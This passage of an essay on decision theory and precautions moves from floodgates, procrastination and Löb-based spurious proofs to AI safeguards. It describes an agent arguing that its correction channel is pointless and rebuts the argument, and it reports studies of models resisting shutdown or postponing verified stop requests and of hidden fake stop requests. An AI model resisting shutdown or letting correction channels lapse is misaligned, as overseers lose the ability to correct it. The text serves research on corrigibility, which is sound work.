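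Copies of a program can face the same problem with precautions even when they all have the same goal. Suppose 1,000 copies each control one floodgate on a river, and all receive the same warning. Closing a gate costs £10. If fewer than 800 gates close, a town will flood, at a cost of £1 million. Each copy aims to minimise the total cost.

A copy that follows causal decision theory will reason that the other 999 gates will either all close or all stay open. Its own gate is unnecessary if they close and ineffective if they stay open. Either way, it saves £10 by leaving its gate open, so every copy does this and the town floods. Unlike the villagers with their sandbags, who decided separately, a copy has no chance of being the one that prevents the flood, because the number of other gates that close will never be exactly 799.

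Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend closing the gate. For an evidential decision theorist, if one copy closes its gate, that is overwhelming evidence that the others are closing theirs, and closing them all costs £10,000, while leaving them all open costs £1 million. A functional decision theorist reaches the same totals by treating the decision as a single output that controls all 1,000 gates. Causal decision theory would also favour closing if every gate had to be closed to protect the town and the copy thought there was more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that all the others would close theirs.

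The evidential and functional theories can disagree if some of the gates run a different program that happens to have made the same choices in the past. An evidential decision theorist may count this record as evidence of what those gates will do now, unless she knows something that explains it away. A functional decision theorist counts those gates only if their program computes the same function as her own. Even true copies may choose differently if their sensors give different readings, so she can't assume that a copy that received no warning will close its gate just because she closes hers.

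Unlike any of the copies, the programmer causes all 1,000 gates to close or stay open when she writes the program. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore write one that closes them.

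## When an agent predicts its own choice

The programmer of the floodgates can decide once and rely on her program to carry out the decision. People have less control over what they will do later. One woman expects to leave an excellent shelter after ten minutes because she left early the last three times, so she concludes that going there is futile. Her prediction may well be right, but it is about her own choice, and it is not obvious that she may treat that choice as a fact about the shelter, like the strength of its roof.

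### Professor Procrastinate

The philosopher Holly Smith published the usual example in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper he is about to give as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will ask someone else and get mediocre comments and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes it, he will get no offer at all. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off until it is too late.

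Actualists say that she should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a version of this view in 1986. Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree about everything Procrastinate is able to do, but they disagree about whether her obligations also depend on what she would do.

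The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to disaster. Suppose the student will kill himself if he gets no offer. Possibilists still say that Procrastinate ought to agree, even though she then won't write the review and he will die. They reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

A friend who knew Procrastinate well would also tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that the friend's advice would be true. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, and who must turn right to save hundreds of lives. We should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This may explain why a friend should give Procrastinate false advice, but it helps her little if she is trying to advise herself.

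Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter's version also gives her two obligations she can't both fulfil. She ought to decline, because declining would turn out better than agreeing. But she also ought to agree and write the review, because doing both would turn out better than declining.

Smith avoids this by narrowing what counts as an option. On her account, Procrastinate can choose today to write the review next week only if wanting to today would lead her to write it then. If she will put it off however keen she is today, then agreeing to the review and writing it is not one of her options today. Securitists rely on a similar idea of what an agent can do. Cohen and Timmerman compare them with actualists and possibilists in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*.

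### A precaution that works only if kept up

The woman with the excellent shelter is in much the same position as Procrastinate. Suppose that leaving early is dangerous because she has to walk home while the bombs are falling. With Bledin's utilities, her prospects might be:

| | Risk of death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Go and stay until the all-clear | 0.5% | 98 |
| Stay at home | 2% | 96 |
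| Go and leave after ten minutes | 3% | 93 |

If *q* is the probability that she stays in the shelter once she is there, going has an expected utility of 93 + 5*q*. This exceeds the 96 she gets from staying at home only if *q* is above 60 per cent. After leaving early three times, she might put *q* at 20 per cent, in which case she should stay at home. If leaving early exposed her only to the same risk as staying at home, going would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above one in three.

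A possibilist could still say that she ought to go and stay there. Christopher Woodard argues that this is hard to believe when only a person's own interests are at stake. In his example, a woman who is afraid of flying would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board and will have wasted the money. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that what matters is what she can control, and that she controls whether she boards.

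For someone choosing a precaution, Woodard's answer seems better. She wants to reduce her risk, which depends on what she will do in the shelter, even if she could easily do something else. Besides comparing the shelter with the supper table, she should look for ways to make herself more likely to stay in the shelter. If a neighbour agrees to sit with her and talk her out of leaving, *q* rises to 80 per cent, and going to the shelter becomes the best choice, with an expected utility of 97.

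The forecast also matters only when she is deciding whether to go, when it counts against going. Once she has been in the shelter for ten minutes and is standing at the door, the record of the last three raids is no evidence of how safe the street is. Leaving still has an expected utility of 93 and staying 98, so the forecast gives her no reason to leave.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

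At the supper table, the woman assigns a probability to a choice she will make later. Some philosophers doubt that she could also assign one to the choice she is making now. Liu and Price ask whether someone can think she is 70 per cent likely to do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no place in deliberation. If they are right, some of causal decision theorists' advice has a problem, because it relies on such probabilities. The man in Damascus was supposed to deliberate until he reached a certain probability of staying, and Gallow's advice to the pauper depended on how likely he was to buy the armour.

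One argument, as Rabinowicz summarises it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, is that a person's willingness to bet on her own choice depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds. Suppose going to the shelter is worth £10 more to a woman than staying at home, and somebody offers her a bet that she will stay at home. If the bet would bring her a profit of £15, she will take it and stay at home to win, whether the stake is £1 or £1,000, because she can make sure that she doesn't lose it. The odds she accepts therefore don't show how probable she thinks it is that she will stay at home, as they normally would for other events.

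Spohn and Levi also argue that probabilities for one's own options would be useless. To find the expected utility of going to the shelter, the woman needs the probability of dying if she goes, but not the probability that she will go. This is Levi's main point in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He denies that he or Spohn ever thought it contradictory, without further assumptions, to assign such probabilities.

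James Joyce replies that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The bet in the example gives the woman a new reason to stay at home, so it changes what it was supposed to measure. Betting is therefore a poor way to discover her opinion about what she will do, but she may still have one. Joyce agrees that such opinions do not help to justify an act, but he thinks an agent must be able to form them while deliberating, or we could make no sense of her agency and freedom.

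Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), answering the main arguments for the thesis and suggesting many uses for these probabilities. According to Vavova, he thinks the thesis has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream views about belief and decision. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by looking at the weather, not by examining your mind. Similarly, if you are still deciding and someone asks what you will do, you normally answer by considering what to do.

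This is a plausible description of ordinary deliberation, but it seems a person can still notice her own record while deliberating. The dispute hardly affects precautions that have to be kept up. Even if the woman can't assign a probability to going to the shelter while she decides whether to go, she can assign one to leaving it later.

### Certain but not beyond control

Many philosophers influenced by Kant hold that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view, and that you can't treat your own choice as certain while you are deciding. Hieronymi, in *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), argues that the two are different but that a prediction can inform a decision. You answer whether you will lose a match by looking at the evidence, as you could for anyone, but you answer whether to lose it by weighing the reasons for and against losing. Evidence that you will lose,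 however strong, is not a decision to lose, though it can help you decide. For example, a player who expects to lose anyway might throw the match to save her strength.

Hieronymi thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on cases like Procrastinate's, in which people predict they will choose badly. She begins with cases in which they predict they will choose well. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You are now confident too, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't have to forget what she said. If anything, you become more convinced that she knows you well.

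Being certain of an outcome is therefore different from thinking that your efforts can't affect it. Hieronymi describes a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a fatal illness, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be unreasonable for the patient to deliberate about whether to become ill. She should accept that it does not depend on her and plan around it, which Hieronymi calls taking the fatalistic attitude. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner because she is certain she will decide to, and it would be unreasonable for her to take the fatalistic attitude to her wedding.

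In the same way, a woman with a reliable shelter may be nearly certain that she will survive the raid because she knows that she always goes there and stays until the end. If she decided that she needn't go because she expected to survive, she would no longer have that reason to expect it.

On this account, Procrastinate's trouble is that her prediction about herself conflicts with what she thinks she should do. Using the prediction isn't itself a mistake. Hieronymi recommends looking first for a way to remove the conflict, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Procrastinate might bet someone that she will write the review. If nothing would work, she should decline to write it. Hieronymi still sees a defect in this, since a person who has to plan around her later decisions can't count on herself.

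It is harder to tell when someone is using a prediction as an excuse. In an example from Stephen White, a man's doctor tells him to follow a strict diet to lower his cholesterol. He has never kept to diets well and thinks he will probably give this one up before it does much good, so he sees little point in passing up the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. White also describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will impress people.

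White argues that nobody may use his own expected failings to gain benefits that he would have to give up if he were more virtuous or strong-willed. This rule excludes Pierre's reasoning, but allows him to reveal the secret now if he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would hurt his friend much more. Hieronymi has a slightly different version of the rule, on which a person's second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons he would act on if he could rely on himself. Pierre is still trying to protect his friend when he tells early to limit the damage, but not when he tells to impress people.

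By this test, the man at lunch may reasonably look for a milder diet he could keep to, but ordering the pizza won't lower his cholesterol. He has also applied a forecast about later meals to this one. If he has a one in twenty chance of keeping to a diet he starts today, he gives up that chance by ordering the pizza. His record may show that the chance is too small to be worth eating a salad, but he can still choose what to order.

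### The five-and-ten problem

People can usually imagine what would happen if they did something they know they won't do. It is hard to write a program that can do this and also work out its own behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take either $5 or $10 and aims only to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code for its surroundings, which pay out whichever amount it takes.

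A program that uses conditional probabilities gets into difficulty as soon as it is certain what it will do. If A is an act it is certain not to perform, P(A) is zero, and the probability of a result B given that act is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a program that relies on proofs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

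This looks safe, because taking $5 is never the better choice. But if the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. It does so because it can prove a statement that we can call S: "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0." The argument begins as follows:

1. Suppose that the program can find a proof of S.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it then takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
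4. It does not take the $10. In elementary logic, a conditional is true if its first part is false, so the second half of S is also true.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

All of this follows from the code, so the program can prove line 5 for itself. It can then prove S by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any system of logic that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

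□(□S → S) → □S

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only for statements X that it can also prove outright. A system that could prove this for every statement, and so prove that its own proofs can be trusted, could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Lines 1 to 5 show that the system can prove the conditional for S, so the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

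Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The program has made no logical mistake, and S is true, but only because the program doesn't take the $10. The program can also prove "if I take $10, I get $10", which follows directly from the code for its surroundings. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply only that the program won't take the $10. Dummett relied on the same feature of the elementary "if" in his reply to the fatalist.

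The same thing can happen when one of the acts is a precaution. Suppose a program can close a floodgate for £10 or leave it open and let a flood do £1 million of damage to a town. It closes the gate unless it finds a proof that closing it would cost more. By the same steps, it can prove "if I leave the gate open, the cost is £1,000,000, and if I close it, the cost is £1,000,010". According to this proof, the town will flood anyway and the £10 would be wasted, so the program leaves the gate open. The town floods, although closing the gate would have kept the water out.

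The result depends partly on details of the program. Demski and Garrabrant's program takes the $5 only when it finds a suitable proof, and takes the $10 by default. They also consider a program that searches for any proof of what the two acts yield, shortest first, and then takes the better act. It takes the $10, because there is a very short proof of the correct values. But if the code for its surroundings is more complicated, the shortest proof may be a spurious one, because a spurious proof can skip the complications.

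Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that we don't understand how anyone works out the consequences of an act, even when the choice is trivial. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will often fail in this way. A person who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would happen if she took the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. These ideas do no harm, because she takes the $10. The program reaches an equally absurd conclusion about taking the $10, and so never takes it.

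### Uncertainty, exploration and the chicken rule

Making the program slightly unsure of what it will do, since its hardware might fail, ensures that the probabilities are defined, but they may still be useless. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a program almost always takes the left-hand path. It would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then probably do harmful things too. So it expects the right-hand path to turn out badly, even if the path itself is safe. Similarly, a program that always left the floodgate open might conclude that it would close the gate only if it had broken down.

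A better repair is to make the program try each act occasionally, so that it learns from experience what the act leads to. This is called epsilon-exploration. It works only if the program can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, the program could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

Exploration can be expensive when the acts are precautions. If the floodgate program randomly leaves the gate open in one flood out of 1,000, it causes an average of about £1,000 of damage per flood to learn about a precaution that costs £10. In the discussion of the online post *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that a program that can't be reset will also sometimes take actions it can't undo, such as shutting itself off.

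An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who applies to be a security guard and whose interviewer can read her code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think it worth punishing. She might then learn that stealing is profitable. But if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that in her code and not hire her.

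Another repair is the chicken rule, under which a program that proves it won't do something immediately does it. If its logic is consistent, the program can never prove that it won't take the $10, because the proof would make it take the $10. It therefore can't prove S, since S and the correct conditional together imply that it won't take the $10. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Vladimir Nesov calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the program's analysis shows that it will take the $5, it can still take the $10 and so make the analysis wrong.

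The chicken rule seems to confirm part of what Levi and Spohn thought, because a program that follows it can't be sure of its choice before it chooses. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell makes a similar but weaker claim about agents in general. She argues that if an agent is free to choose, its act can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it never decides at random. This allows that the agent may often accurately predict things it is still deliberating about.

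### Troll Bridge

Demski also describes a problem called Troll Bridge, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. A program can cross a bridge, worth 10, or wade through a stream, worth 0. If the program crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and its logic is inconsistent. The program chooses the act for which it can prove the highest value. In effect, this includes a chicken rule. If the program could prove that it won't cross, it could also prove "if I cross, I get 10", because the first part would be false, and it would then cross. It can reason about itself as follows:

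1. Suppose that the program can prove that crossing leads to −10, but crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. Since it does cross, its logic can prove that it crosses, and so can prove two different values for the same outcome. Its logic is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the value is −10.
5. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

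By Löb's theorem, the program can then prove that crossing leads to −10, so it wades. One defense of this decision is that a program that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski accepts that staying off the bridge makes sense for such a program, but finds it strange that the program is certain of an explosion.

The version with probabilities is harder to defend. The program now chooses the act with the higher expected utility, except that an explicit chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the program crosses because of this rule. A similar proof makes the program certain that crossing will end in an explosion, although one would expect it to assign this a low probability and accept the small risk for the 10. It would not cross even if the explosion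 reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes a learning program that may cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again. Random exploration also fails if the troll counts it as a bad reason for crossing.

Demski compares this with the smoking lesion. The program refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that something was wrong with it, just as the evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In a similar example from chess, a player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves. So she decides against the move, even though she has already worked out how to win.

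The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem but allows another bad argument in Troll Bridge. One could block this argument too by letting the program's probabilities depart slightly from what it can prove. Demski finds that unprincipled, because the program would then make better decisions only by reasoning less accurately. He also concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept that some programs will fail it. Accepting this seems reasonable for a program that controls a floodgate, since the river's level doesn't depend on the program's reasons for closing the gate.

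### Choice in a deterministic machine

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) gives a simpler account of how a machine can choose even if its choice is already determined. In the first of two stages, the machine works out which acts are possible and what each would lead to. In the second, it picks the act whose result it prefers and performs it. The second stage determines which act occurs, but the theory used in the first does not specify that act.

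McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows from doing act *a* in situation *s*. In his example, greedy John can do either of two acts, one that leads to his having $2 million and one that leads to his having $1 million, and he prefers to be richer. These facts, together with a rule that John does whatever leads to the situation he prefers, imply that he takes the $2 million. To reach that decision, he also had to represent the $1 million as the result of an act open to him, even though he was never going to perform that act.

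McCarthy counts this as a simple form of free will. It depends on how a machine reaches its decision as well as on what it does. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing the results of different moves has it, but a program that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. Deciding whether to push through a thorny bush, after weighing the danger to your eyes, is an exercise of free will in his sense, but blinking when something flies at your eye is not.

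This separation would protect a program from the spurious proof. The result of taking the $10 is $10 even if the program takes the $5. Unlike an elementary conditional, Result(a, s) does not take on arbitrary values when *a* isn't performed. A floodgate program built this way could know from its own code that it would leave the gate open, and still calculate that closing it would keep the town dry. If it then followed its rule of choosing the better result, it would close the gate, and the supposed knowledge would be false.

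But someone has to separate the program from its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant say that this is most of the work, and that it is easy only for someone looking at the problem from outside. Garrabrant gives an example in which two copies of a program each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If each copy treats the other's choice as a fixed part of its surroundings and has proved that the other will take $5, taking $10 seems to earn it nothing. Both then take $5, although they could have had $10 each.

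A machine may also have to predict its own later choices. McCarthy notes that chess programs consider the opponent's possible replies to their next move, and then their own possible answers to those replies. Such a program normally assumes that it will find the best move when its turn comes, just as a possibilist would tell Procrastinate to assume that she can write the review. If the program plays endgames badly, this assumption can lead it to exchange queens and enter an ending that a stronger player would win but that it will probably lose. It would do better to predict its later moves from its past games and keep the queens on the board, as long as it does not use that prediction to choose its moves once the endgame has begun.

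## Safeguards on AI agents

A chess program that expects to play endgames badly can sensibly keep its queens on the board. But an AI agent might use a forecast about itself to argue against the safeguards that let people correct it. In an invented example, an agent looks after a company's servers, and its instructions include maintaining a channel through which the company can retrain it or switch it off. It reasons as follows:

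1. Either my values are good or they are bad.
2. If they are good, correction is unnecessary.
3. If they are bad, I will not accept correction, so the channel will be ineffective.
4. Either way, maintaining the channel is pointless.

### The states the agent leaves out

Line 3 is false for many agents. An agent might have learned in training to flatter customers or to be careless with their data, and still let its developers retrain it. Suppose the channel costs 1 unit to maintain and an uncorrected flaw does 100 units of harm. There are then at least three states:

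| | Good values | Flawed values, accepts correction | Flawed values, resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the channel | −1 | −1 | −101 |
| Let it lapse | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The agent considers only the first and last columns, in which letting the channel lapse is better by 1. In the middle column, maintaining it is better by 99. Maintaining the channel is therefore better if the middle column has a probability above 1 per cent. An agent could think it 90 per cent likely that its values are good and 8 per cent likely that it would resist, and still have a reason to maintain it.

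Whether someone is killed in an air raid depends partly on whether they take precautions, which the fatalist ignores. The agent's present values don't depend on its choice about precautions, so its main mistake is to overlook a possibility for what those values are. If it reasoned instead about the values it will end up with, it would make the fatalist's mistake too, because those values may depend on whether anyone can correct it.

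Line 2 is also doubtful, because an agent with good values may be about to delete the only copy of a database in the mistaken belief that there is a backup. But the company might also retrain a good agent by mistake and make it worse. A full table would need a column for that possibility, just as the air raid table needed one for people who would die only if they took shelter.

An agent that has examined its values and found them good may still be flawed, because an agent with flawed values may well approve of them too. If training produces 90 good agents and 10 flawed ones, and all 100 approve of their own values, an agent that approves of its values still has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed.

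An agent that says "I will not accept correction" is also predicting its own choice. The company then has a reason to add controls that work without the agent's cooperation, but the prediction doesn't give the agent a reason to refuse correction when it comes, just as the woman's record of leaving shelters gave her no reason to leave this one. If the agent runs in many copies, like the floodgate program, they may all let their correction channels lapse for the same reason.

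The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, even where resisting would be ethical. Anthropic admits that this may have drawbacks, but accepts them because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. It accepts that people will sometimes correct a good agent by mistake so that they can correct flawed ones.

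Under the constitution, Claude should also behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and be careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. This rules out skipping a precaution just because the situation is probably a test. Suppose an agent thinks a test is 95 per cent likely, and the precaution means giving up 1 unit of value but would prevent 100 units of harm if the situation is real. The expected benefit is 5 units, so the precaution is still worth taking. Tests can have real consequences too, since developers may use the results to decide what to release.

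### Indifference to shutdown

A designer might try to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown rather than persuade it to accept shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that this is difficult. Under seemingly innocuous conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to bring that about. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient they are, the more they will give up now to influence whether someone presses the button later.

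An agent that valued the two outcomes exactly equally would leave the button alone, but any small improvement to either outcome would give it a preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes agents that would still lack a preference after such an improvement. He calls a possible "life" of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

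Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making you prefer it to pistachio. Under POST, no improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

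Real agents rarely choose between definite lengths. Resisting shutdown usually makes a longer life more probable, so the argument needs some further conditions:

- The agent has preferences only between options that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. This follows from POST and three other conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy.
- If the agent lacks a preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely.
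- The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among those that remain.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that gives some probability to the same lengths, is at least as good given each of them, and is better given at least one.

The first two conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. With the other two, they imply that it never resists shutdown. In his example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting costs it one paperclip. Its total output and the probability of each result are:

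| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options only within each column. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the neutral agent allows it.

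The fatalist compares dying in the shelter with dying at the supper table in the same way. Thornley denies that this is a mistake for the neutral agent. The fatalist's listener cares whether she lives or dies, but the neutral agent has no preference between two paperclips with late shutdown and one with early shutdown. Comparing only outcomes with the same shutdown time therefore leaves out nothing the agent cares about.

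Thornley adds further conditions to show that such agents can still be useful. The agent then adds up an option's expected utility given each possible length, and ignores how probable the option makes each length. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. It counts the first option as 1 + 1 and the second as 0 + 3, so it chooses the second. It behaves as you would if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment. You would still save money, but would think it "pointless" to resist death. The agent doesn't have to believe anything false, though, and may know that it could avoid shutdown.

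### What indifference does not secure

Neutral agents can be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will make another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing makes immediate shutdown 99 per cent likely, compared with 1 per cent for working. But for any given shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more than working, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

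Resisting shutdown is also not always costly in Thornley's sense. An agent may build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. An agent may also treat having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful. If it then expects to make ten paperclips at the next step instead of two, resisting is no longer worse given late shutdown, and Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because an agent that resists to get this evidence will do so using as few resources as possible, and will probably fail.

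A neutral agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it receives good news. In one of his examples, a coin flip determines whether the agent can go on to make $3. Building a robot that protects the agent only when the coin lands the right way would raise its expected earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, without changing its earnings given early shutdown. The agent therefore builds the robot, but it would not if the robot cost $1.

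The shutdown mechanism may also break. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists four parts of corrigibility, as Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley leaves repair out of his definition of the shutdown problem.

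Neutrality seems to give an agent no reason to make repairs. Suppose the cable to the shutdown button is loose, though it might still work, and fixing it would use up one paperclip. The repair would make early shutdown more likely and leave the agent with one paperclip fewer however long it runs. A neutral paperclip-maker won't make this repair, just as it won't give up a paperclip to cut the cable. Thornley notes a related fault in earlier proposals, whose agents behave as if certain they won't be shut down and so have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. His agents behave as if they can't affect the chance of shutdown, which removes some problems but doesn't give them a reason to fix the cable.

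Developers could train the agent to value a working cable for its own sake, as they might train it not to steal. It would then repair the cable if it valued a working one more than a paperclip. But this relies on giving the agent the right values, and POST was meant as a safeguard in case that fails. It would be safer for people to inspect the cable themselves.

Thorstad objects more broadly that work on the shutdown problem has produced designs that greatly reduce performance, and that existing arguments don't establish that shutdown resistance would lead to catastrophe. Thornley reports that a method for training agents to satisfy POST has worked well on simple learning agents. That supports the claim that POST is trainable, but doesn't show how much POST would reduce a capable agent's performance.

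### When agents receive a request to stop

In one early test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how they should shut down. Thorstad infers that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance.

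*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove one source of confusion by letting models check whether a request to stop carried a trusted operator's signature. It inserted these requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). With six kinds of request at ten points in each session, this came to 63,000 tests.

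The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a fake request to stop inside a file or query result. In that last test, the model should keep working. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
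|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, ignoring a request to stop can be a sensible precaution against impostors, so a model that always stops isn't necessarily safer. But doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine.

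The models' stated reasons mostly concerned the task or the sender. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22 per cent put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14.4 per cent cited work that was nearly finished. Kimi, for example, verified one request and then postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A warning that the budget was nearly spent sometimes made a model hurry to finish instead of stopping. Biyani and colleagues do not list the pointlessness of stopping as a separate reason. However, another AI model sorted the reasons, and about half the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave none.

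A low rate of bad behaviour in such tests can also be misleading. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choices between losing a goal and doing harm. When the model had to find the relevant facts with tools, its rate of harmful action fell, mostly because it never got as far as doing the harm or refusing. It also refused more often when the context was fictional, so a model may behave better in an invented story than elsewhere.

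### Looking for safety evidence

An agent may also decide that it isn't worth finding out whether a precaution is needed. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this with 900 scenarios in which a model was about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. The model could inspect the safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The scenarios varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspection and how the evidence was presented. Each model went through every scenario five times.

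| Model | Inspected | Inspected as severity rose from negligible to high | Inspected as probability rose from 10% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% to nearly all | Nearly all throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% to nearly all | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

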